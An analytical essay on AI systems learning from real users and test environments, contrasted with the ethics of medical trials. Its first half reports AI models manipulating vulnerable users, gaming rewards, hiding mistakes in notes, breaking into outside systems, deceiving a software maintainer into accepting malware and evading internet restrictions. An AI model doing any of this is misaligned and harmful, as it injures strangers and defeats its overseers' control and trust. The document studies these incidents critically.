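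Flattery also does a milder kind of harm, for which the evidence is better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. People who got a flattering chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A system that learns from ratings like these will learn to give the flattering answers that cause this harm.

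### Manipulating the few

Researchers had described a worse version of this problem before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky habits, and political questions. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the answer, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings before the next round.

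The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. A booking assistant told users their booking had gone through when it had failed. A therapy chatbot advised a simulated user, who was recovering from addiction, to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

In another test, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and manipulated them while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A model that can tell two groups of users apart can earn high ratings from both by treating them differently.

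This targeting makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of conversations are manipulative, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a more than one-in-three chance of seeing none of them. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could miss the behaviour too. Extra safety training and using a second model to filter bad answers out of the training data both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler.

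The experiment used models that were tiny by current standards and involved no real people, so it cannot show how often users come to harm. Later studies, which did not replicate the experiment exactly, have found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, the trained model gained 4.9% in vote share and produced 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation almost tripled. The models became less truthful despite instructions to stay truthful, because the simulated audiences rewarded whatever persuaded them.

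### Learning from live users at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, learns from its users much faster than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Its Tab feature suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a cycle of about two hours in which the company sent users a new version of the model, collected their reactions, and trained the next version on them. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

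Cursor gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The company reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

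This is online learning on real people, but each trial distracts a programmer only for a moment, and the programmer can undo it. The reward still has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because a programmer might accept code with a subtle security flaw and the model would receive a reward of 0.75 for it.

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports that Cursor could release an improved version about every five hours, and describes two ways the agent learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not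 written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

Neither habit probably did more to users than waste some of their time. But the company learned of each failure from what happened to them. These trials have no end date and no human chooses each one, unlike the experiments that researchers ran on users of Facebook, Koko and Reddit.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, tests led OpenAI's agents to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had no part in the tests, whereas Cursor's users had at least chosen the product.

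The agents were taking a cybersecurity exam in which each had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the exam had 898 problems, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed during the incident, on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' computers.

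Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by then, but they continued because they had read in a public description of the exam that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the rest of the attack gained them nothing.

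This intrusion is the clearest case of harm. OpenAI accepts responsibility for it, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath, according to a lawsuit described in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. The attack caused no known physical harm.

It is less clear whether trial-and-error learning caused the break-in. It happened during an evaluation, which measures what a model can do and does not normally change its policy. The agents weren't exploring to improve their later behaviour, so by the rough test for separating exploration from ordinary error, the break-in was an ordinary error.

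However, training had shaped that behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to find hidden files and test the system's limits had become more common as the run went on. Training then reinforced these attempts, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics in the exam. Agents had also reached the internet without permission in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had suspected in early August that training was the key to understanding the incident, and OpenAI's fuller account, published later that month, partly supports him.

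People discovered the problem late at each stage. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

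### A murder tip, a health portal and a software maintainer

Many of the other incidents of 2026 did less damage but took far longer to find. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

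Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, which is not clearly either training or evaluation. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model seems to have been producing sample content, and there is no sign that it was trying to mislead the police. The main fault was an omission by the designers, as with the cleaning robot whose reward ignored vases.

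The tip went to spam and never reached a detective, so the harm was potential rather than actual. If it had got through, detectives could have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

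A month before the tip, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the portal held combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was reviewing its agents' internet use "during training and evaluation", so the intrusion probably happened during one or the other.

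California makes a stronger claim. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the state alleges that the company's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both accounts could be true, since non-public data need not be personal. The evidence so far establishes the intrusion, but nobody has alleged that it harmed a patient.

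In a third case, an AI model directly targeted a person during an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real software maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a shared project. It invented identities to pressure this person into accepting malware. Hindustan Times reports that the institute recorded 19 actions of this general kind, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

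The maintainer suffered a small harm by having to deal with a real attempt at deception. The malware risked much greater harm because it could have spread to anyone who used the software. The institute reported the behaviour in August, and Anthropic described it in more detail on 23 October. Anthropic found in its review that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even when told that it was dealing with real developers.

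### Failures in security tests

In four more of Anthropic's incidents, a misconfigured test environment left the model connected to the internet during an evaluation. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system, where, according to Hindustan Times, it read a user's personal information.

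These cases harmed at least the owners of the data and systems. Google and Meta had similar failures. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a security test in May, and disclosed it only after a newspaper asked.

Anthropic's searches show why these incidents take so long to find. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents on 24 July. The earliest dated from April, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The search had missed some transcripts, and the Opus 4.6 case, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

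### How many incidents are there?

OpenAI now keeps a public page of incidents in which its models did something their developers had not authorised. By mid-October it listed 19, the earliest from January. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. In another, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model being tested on 26 June made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model described the money as "effectively abandoned".

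Some entries involve no outsider and describe models that altered their own working notes to hide mistakes, including one case during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI also warned that individual reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Developers can only report what they have looked for and found, and they choose which findings to publish.

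The total is higher than the published count. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, says that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents by then, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that the company itself reported these losses of control, and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. Some may have harmed no one. A rate also can't be calculated without the number of training and test runs.

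### Rewards for undetected cheating

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the Hugging Face attack may have begun with rewards in earlier training. Automated graders score most of an agent's practice attempts. If a grader doesn't detect that an agent cheated, it rewards the attempt, and training makes that kind of cheating more likely.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds one time in twenty. Cheating always produces the right answer, but the grader catches it half the time. If a success earns 1 and anything else earns 0, honest attempts average 0.05 and cheating averages 0.5, so the agent will learn to cheat.

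If the developers deduct 1 for each cheat they catch, the average reward for cheating falls to 0, slightly below that for honest work. But on a problem with no honest solution, honest work also earns 0, and the agent will again learn to cheat if the grader misses slightly more than half of the cheats. To avoid this, developers need to reward the agent for reporting that a problem is impossible, which OpenAI says it has started to do.

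Direct evidence supports Bengio's account. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced the kind of probing that later appeared in the exam. In the hospital data case, the automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, without consistently treating the unauthorised access as a problem. OpenAI has since reported that one of its graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings on 6 October, so the graders need monitoring too. Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded its models for getting around restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*.

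It is less clear that rewards explain Anthropic's own break-ins. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The company found examples of it in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. This finding suggests that better graders would not have prevented every incident. It does not count against Bengio's account of OpenAI's agents, because that account concerns cheating, which is a different fault.

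### Poor security

Other critics mostly blame the companies' security. California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, talk of rogue AI distracts from an ordinary failure to contain a known hazard. No court has ruled on the state's claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the American broadcaster NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, KPBS, 2026).

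Much of what the companies themselves found supports the critics. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI ran the exam without the safeguards of its public products or the monitoring it used on many training runs. In later tests, its models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. OpenAI also estimates its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

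But security failures do not fully explain what the agents did once they got out. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that judgement. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the same test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, given the same opportunity to do harm, did so about 30% of the time, so the difference must come from the models.

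Bengio explains why an agent would look for answers on someone else's computer, and the critics explain why it was able to get there. Both conditions had to hold at Hugging Face. Containment is more urgent for protecting strangers, because even a badly trained agent cannot hurt people it cannot reach. It protects users less, because a useful agent eventually needs access to their files, messages and money, and their safety then depends much more on what the agent learned in training.

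### What the companies changed

OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all traffic from these activities. It has also improved the graders that judge how an agent completed a task. When a severe alert arrives, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to Techzine, OpenAI has set aside for monitoring 20% of the computing power it uses for training and evaluation. The company also paused some training and limited the internal use of its newest models.

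An incident on 20 September suggests that monitoring shortens the delay in stopping an agent but does not remove it. During training, an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that the monitoring system detected this in about 15 minutes and a researcher began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours. That is much faster than the months other cases took, but an agent can send many messages in that time, and the agents at Hugging Face did most of their damage in two and a half days.

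Anthropic has similarly cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and it has moved some tests offline or dropped them. When it tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every case in its October report, but the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already explained that security tests are particularly risky because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because companies run them many thousands of times, so even a small risk per run adds up.

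Outsiders are starting to check some of this work. OpenAI announced in November that four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic has given METR wide access to information about its incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information.

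On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a new case in which an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so nobody's email leaked. According to *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026), this happened during training, on a task that only required the agent to create a document. OpenAI is unsure of the cause but suspects that the behaviour came from safety training meant to teach its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

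## How does medicine limit experiments on patients?

Before a company can try a new drug on anyone, it needs permission from a drug regulator and an ethics committee, and the consent of the person taking it. Doctors and lawmakers added many of these limits after experiments that injured or killed people. Experiments on patients are still risky, but the limits affect who takes the risk, how many people face it at once and when the experiment has to stop.

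### Consent and review

In December 1946, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg put 23 German physicians and administrators on trial. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Doctors Trial*, German doctors had experimented on thousands of concentration camp prisoners without their consent, most of whom died or were permanently injured. The judges convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. Their verdict, in August 1947, included ten rules for experiments on people, now called *The Nuremberg Code*.

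The first rule makes voluntary consent essential. Participants must be free to refuse, and must know the purpose of the experiment, how long it will last and what could go wrong. The other rules mostly limit what researchers may do even to a willing volunteer. Researchers must first have results from animal experiments. They may not run an experiment that they have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps if they take part themselves. They must be ready to stop if continuing seems likely to cause serious injury, and participants may leave if they feel unable to go on.

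The Nuremberg Code had no means of enforcement. The US Public Health Service had been studying untreated syphilis since 1932 in 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of whom had the disease. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not obtain informed consent. Penicillin was the preferred treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. The study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg verdict, and ended only after the Associated Press reported on it. The men were harmed because researchers withheld a known cure, so a ban on risky new treatments would not have protected them.

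Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required institutions receiving federal money for health research to have review boards, which are independent committees that must approve research on people before it starts. The law also created a commission to identify the ethical principles that should guide such research. The commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces it in *Read the Belmont Report*.

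The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, which means people must receive the relevant information, understand it and choose freely. Beneficence requires researchers to reduce risks and show that the likely benefits justify the remaining risks. Justice concerns who bears the risks. In the nineteenth century, researchers experimented mostly on poor patients in hospital wards, while the benefits went largely to private patients. The commission saw the same unfairness at Tuskegee, where researchers used poor, rural Black men to study a disease that also affects other groups.

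The commission accepted some risk, because "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful". It wanted to separate research, which tests a hypothesis to learn something general, from ordinary care, in which a doctor may try something unusual but only to help one patient. A board should review any activity with an element of research.

Doctors' associations have their own code, the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) describes the latest revision, from October 2024. The revision treats consent as a continuing process instead of a single signature, and encourages researchers to include groups that trials have often left out. Excluding people protects them from a trial's risks, but their doctors may later have to prescribe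 the drug without knowing how it affects patients like them.

### When doctors may let chance decide

Many trials assign treatments to patients at random, which seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to offer the best treatment available. The usual answer is that such a trial is ethical only under equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this uncertainty must exist among medical experts as a group, and that most people had wrongly looked for it in the individual doctor.

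*Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) calls the usual version of equipoise "theoretical equipoise". It exists only while the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced, so a doctor's hunch is enough to end it. The trial's own results will also end it almost at once. If the first patient on the new treatment lives and the first on the old one dies, the evidence already favors the new treatment. Thompson sampling would then give the new treatment more often, but a doctor who insisted on exact balance would have to abandon the trial.

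Other writers had accepted that trials and a doctor's duty to each patient could not be reconciled. The statistician Paul Meier thought most people would give up a modest expected benefit so that others could learn something valuable. Another writer suggested that only an ethics that justified conscripting patients could defend existing practice. Freedman called such proposals "counsels of desperation", and doubted that enough very sick people would volunteer for a treatment their doctors thought worse.

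Freedman's alternative, "clinical equipoise", exists when the expert community has not agreed on which treatment is better. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment can still take part in a trial, as long as she accepts that competent colleagues disagree. Freedman also required that a successful trial be likely to settle the disagreement, so a trial too small to convince anyone fails his test, even if every patient in it does well.

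Freedman's main argument was that good medicine depends on shared evidence. Doctors earn their licences by learning what the profession has established, and no court would hold a doctor liable for malpractice because she ignored a hunch that her colleagues did not share.

Critics reply that a patient wants the treatment most likely to work, whether or not the profession has agreed on which one that is. If the evidence so far gives the new treatment an 80% chance of being better, a patient who knows this might reasonably refuse to be assigned a treatment at random. Clinical equipoise explains why the doctor may offer the trial, but it doesn't show that joining is in the patient's interest, so the patient's consent has to provide the rest of the justification. Freedman himself noticed that patients who hear "we do not know" may think the evidence is balanced, when the doctor means only that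 no controlled study has reached statistical significance.

### From animals to thousands of patients

Drug developers first test a drug in the laboratory and then on animals. Before they can start trials on people in the United States, they must send the animal results and a detailed plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review them. The FDA can stop the trial if, for example, the risk to participants is unreasonable.

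The FDA's *Step 3* describes four phases of testing on people:

- Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks for side effects and a tolerable dose. About 70% of drugs go on to the next phase.
- Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients with the disease. About a third of drugs continue.
- Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Between 25% and 30% of drugs move on.
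- Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval.

Multiplying these rates suggests that about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Because the first groups tested are small, relatively few people take the drugs that fail early.

The rule of three implies that even a phase 3 trial is too small to rule out very rare harms, so some will appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

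### Raising the dose

Animal tests give a rough idea of a safe starting dose, but someone has to be the first to take each higher dose. Researchers testing cancer drugs have long used a rule called "3+3". They give three patients a low dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one of the three reacts, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three reacts. If two or more patients at a dose react, the researchers stop raising the dose and usually recommend a lower one for later trials.

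If p is the chance that a patient has a serious reaction at a particular dose, the chance that the rule moves on to a higher dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients reacts. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three does. If p is 0.3, the terms are 0.343 and 0.151, for a total of 0.494. The rule therefore has about a 49% chance of moving past a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients, and a 17% chance of moving past one that seriously harms half of them.

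The rule makes these mistakes because three patients provide little evidence. Even if the true rate of serious reactions were 63%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the three had one. The rule also ignores what happened at other doses. Newer designs, such as the continual reassessment method, fit a curve to the results from every dose and use it to choose the next dose.

How bad the 49% figure is depends on who the patients are. Someone with advanced cancer may accept a serious reaction for a chance of benefit, and too low a dose may not help her. A healthy volunteer has no disease for the drug to treat, so even a small risk of lasting injury is much harder to justify.

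### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Its developers hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Six men received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the six in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions began only ten minutes apart.

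The first severe headaches came between 50 and 90 minutes after infusion. The sixth man received the drug about an hour after the first, so the headaches came too late to protect the others. All six had a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases a flood of signalling molecules that can damage the body's own organs. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and some suffered permanent injury, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research.

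If the researchers had waited two hours after dosing the first man, they would probably have harmed only him. The trial's approvals did not require them to wait. A panel of statisticians and doctors reconstructed what the reviewers had asked in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The ethics committee questioned the volunteers' payment and wanted a simpler information sheet. In a letter, an immunologist told the committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but "cannot be completely excluded". Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the interval between one volunteer's dose and the next.

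The animal tests had also misled the developers. *TGN1412*, a later review, explains that the developers had based the starting dose on a fraction of the dose that seemed harmless in animals. But the drug was far more potent in humans than in monkeys. The monkeys had released small amounts of the same signalling molecules, which the reviewers thought should have prompted more caution.

The British government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006). *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* (CORDIS) reports that, for drugs of this kind, the group wanted researchers to give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to develop. In 2007, European regulators issued guidance that made staggered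 dosing the expected approach when a new drug might be especially dangerous.

The Royal Statistical Society's panel wanted researchers to justify the length of the wait in writing and to account for delays in laboratory results. In the TGN1412 trial, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions, so the doctors did not have the results as the men became ill.

### The BIA 10-2474 trial

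Waiting longer before giving a drug to a second person helps only if the harm appears quickly. In January 2016, a research centre in Rennes, France, was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug intended for conditions such as chronic pain and anxiety. Volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious problems. In the next stage, people took smaller doses every day.

The highest daily dose was 50 milligrams, half of the largest single dose, but over five days it added up to 250 milligrams. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports serious adverse events in six participants, all of whom had taken the highest daily dose. One of them died. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a possible threshold that the earlier safety data gave no reason to expect. Waiting a few hours between volunteers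 would not have revealed it.

The researchers had one warning when a volunteer went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, but the others in his group still received another dose the next morning. French government inspectors later criticised the research centre for this. Although the volunteers had consented at the start, the inspectors said the centre should have told the others what had happened so that they could decide whether to continue.

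Animals had died in earlier studies meant to find the highest tolerable dose, according to *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*. Such deaths are common in these studies, so they do not by themselves show that the human trial was reckless. After long investigations, American and European regulators concluded that the drug had harmed people through an effect unrelated to its intended target. Knowledge about similar drugs could not have revealed this danger, because hundreds of people had taken other drugs with the same target without similar injuries, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

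*Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose human doses, concludes that they should raise doses more slowly and monitor volunteers' brains when a drug acts on the nervous system. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017 to cover repeated doses as well as first ones.

### Looking at the results early

Large trials can last for years, and the results may show that one treatment is better long before the end. Many trials therefore have a monitoring committee, independent of the investigators, that sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial. The doctors treating the patients usually do not see these early results, so they cannot be biased by them.

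Freedman objected that this arrangement does not rescue theoretical equipoise. A doctor who deliberately avoids learning which treatment is working better is like one who refuses to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. Under clinical equipoise, the committee has a more defensible job, which is to judge when the evidence is strong enough that no open-minded expert would still prefer the worse-performing treatment.

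Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of wrongly concluding that one treatment is better. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a committee checks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time a difference passes this test, it will reach that wrong conclusion in about 14% of trials of equally good treatments. The rate would be 23% if each check used entirely separate patients, but it is lower because each check includes the patients from the earlier ones.

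In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping rule that demands much stronger evidence early on. With five checks, the trial stops at check number k if

|Z| ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k)

where Z is the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance. The threshold starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last check, close to the 1.96 that a trial with a single check would use. The overall false-positive rate stays at 5%.

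In a trial of 500 patients, split equally between two treatments and with about 60% surviving overall, these are the gaps in survival that would stop the trial, in percentage points:

| Patients so far | Using the 5% level every time | Using O'Brien and Fleming's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 45 |
| 200 | 14 | 22 |
| 300 | 11 | 15 |
| 400 | 10 | 11 |
| 500 | 9 | 9 |

If the true survival rates were 50% and 70%, as in the earlier hospital example, the trial would stop by the third check more than 80% of the time. By then, 150 patients would have had the worse treatment, compared with 250 in a trial that ran to the end, so about 20 fewer patients would die.

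Early stopping also makes treatments look better than they are. A trial can stop at the second check only if the observed gap is at least 22 points, although the true gap in this example is 20. Doctors who rely on the published figure will expect too much. Committees also have to watch for harm, and they often act on weaker evidence when a new treatment seems to be killing people.

### The newborns in Michigan

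Even with early stopping, half of the patients get the worse treatment until the trial ends. Adaptive randomisation, which includes Thompson sampling, gives later patients a higher chance of getting whichever treatment is doing better so far. The best-known trial of this method was in newborn babies with failing lungs.

In the early 1980s, the surgeon Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan were treating such babies with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body while the lungs recover. Their earlier results were so good that they did not want to give half the babies in a trial standard care. Instead, they used a "play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each draw decides the next baby's treatment. The urn then gains another ball for that treatment if the baby survives, or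 one for the other treatment if the baby dies.

The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one standard-care ball. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of getting standard care, got it, and died. That death raised the odds to three to one in favour of ECMO for the third baby, and they rose further with each survivor. The third baby and the next nine all got ECMO and survived. When Bartlett's team published the results in 1985, 11 babies had received ECMO and one standard care.

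Critics argued that one baby could not show how well standard care worked. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, the chance of that baby being the only one on standard care would be one in 12, or about 8%. That would be above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and statisticians disagreed about how to allow for the changing odds.

Supporters pointed to past records, which suggested that about 80% of babies this sick would die without ECMO. If that figure was right, 11 survivors in a row could hardly have been luck. But care for newborns was improving, and the next trial, at Harvard, showed that the old records were unreliable. Babies in that trial had equal odds of getting either treatment until four had died on one of them. Four of the ten babies on standard care died, when the records had led the researchers to expect eight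 or nine deaths. All nine babies on ECMO survived. The Harvard team then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and 19 survived.

Many doctors in Britain were still unconvinced, and a larger trial there assigned 185 babies to ECMO or standard care with equal odds. The results were published in 1996. Of the 92 babies assigned to standard care, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO. The organisers stopped recruiting early on the advice of their monitoring committee. If every baby in the trial had been assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer would probably have died.

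People who thought the American trials had settled the question can attribute those 24 deaths to excessive doubt. But the doubt came partly from how the Michigan team had run its trial. The team's method protected the babies in the trial but failed Freedman's second condition, because it could not persuade doctors who disagreed. A larger trial with more babies on standard care might have settled the question sooner, although British doctors might still have wanted evidence from their own hospitals.

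### Should a trial shift patients to the better treatment?

The case for assigning more patients to the treatment that is ahead is that patients in a trial should benefit from its earlier results. People may also be more willing to join if they have a better than even chance of getting that treatment.

However, unequal groups make the comparison less precise. A trial with 100 patients on each treatment is about as precise as one with 150 on the better treatment and 75 on the worse. If the survival rates are again 50% and 70%, the unequal trial gives 25 fewer patients the worse treatment, which prevents about five deaths. But it needs 25 more patients in total, so it takes longer.

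The delay can matter more than the five lives. If the trial enrols one in ten patients with the disease, about 225 patients outside it will be treated while it recruits the extra 25. If they all get the worse treatment because it is still standard, about 45 more of them will die than if the trial had finished sooner. Shifting makes much more sense for a rare disease where nearly every patient joins the trial, because the delay affects few patients outside it.

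An adaptive trial can also mislead if conditions change while it runs. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and a trial splits its first 100 patients evenly between them. Half of the patients survive, but chance puts one treatment slightly ahead, so 80 of the next 100 patients get it. Meanwhile, nursing care improves and survival rises to 70% on both treatments. The favoured treatment will have an overall survival rate of 62% and the other 56%, only because a larger share of its patients came later. Statisticians can correct for this by comparing patients who joined at about the same time, but the correction works poorly if very few of the later patients got the other treatment.

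Shifting the odds gradually also raises an ethical objection. If the evidence justifies giving three patients in four the new treatment, it is hard to explain to the fourth why she should get the old one. On Freedman's view, equal odds are acceptable while experts still disagree, and the trial should end once they have enough evidence to agree. A defender of shifting can answer that evidence builds up gradually, and that a patient who has to accept some chance of the worse treatment would prefer one in four to one in two.

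Trial designers can compromise by starting with equal odds of receiving each treatment and limiting how far those odds can shift. A limit of two to one would have assigned more of the Michigan babies to standard care, and some of them might have died. It would also have given other doctors a meaningful comparison between the treatments.

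## Do medicine's rules fit AI systems?

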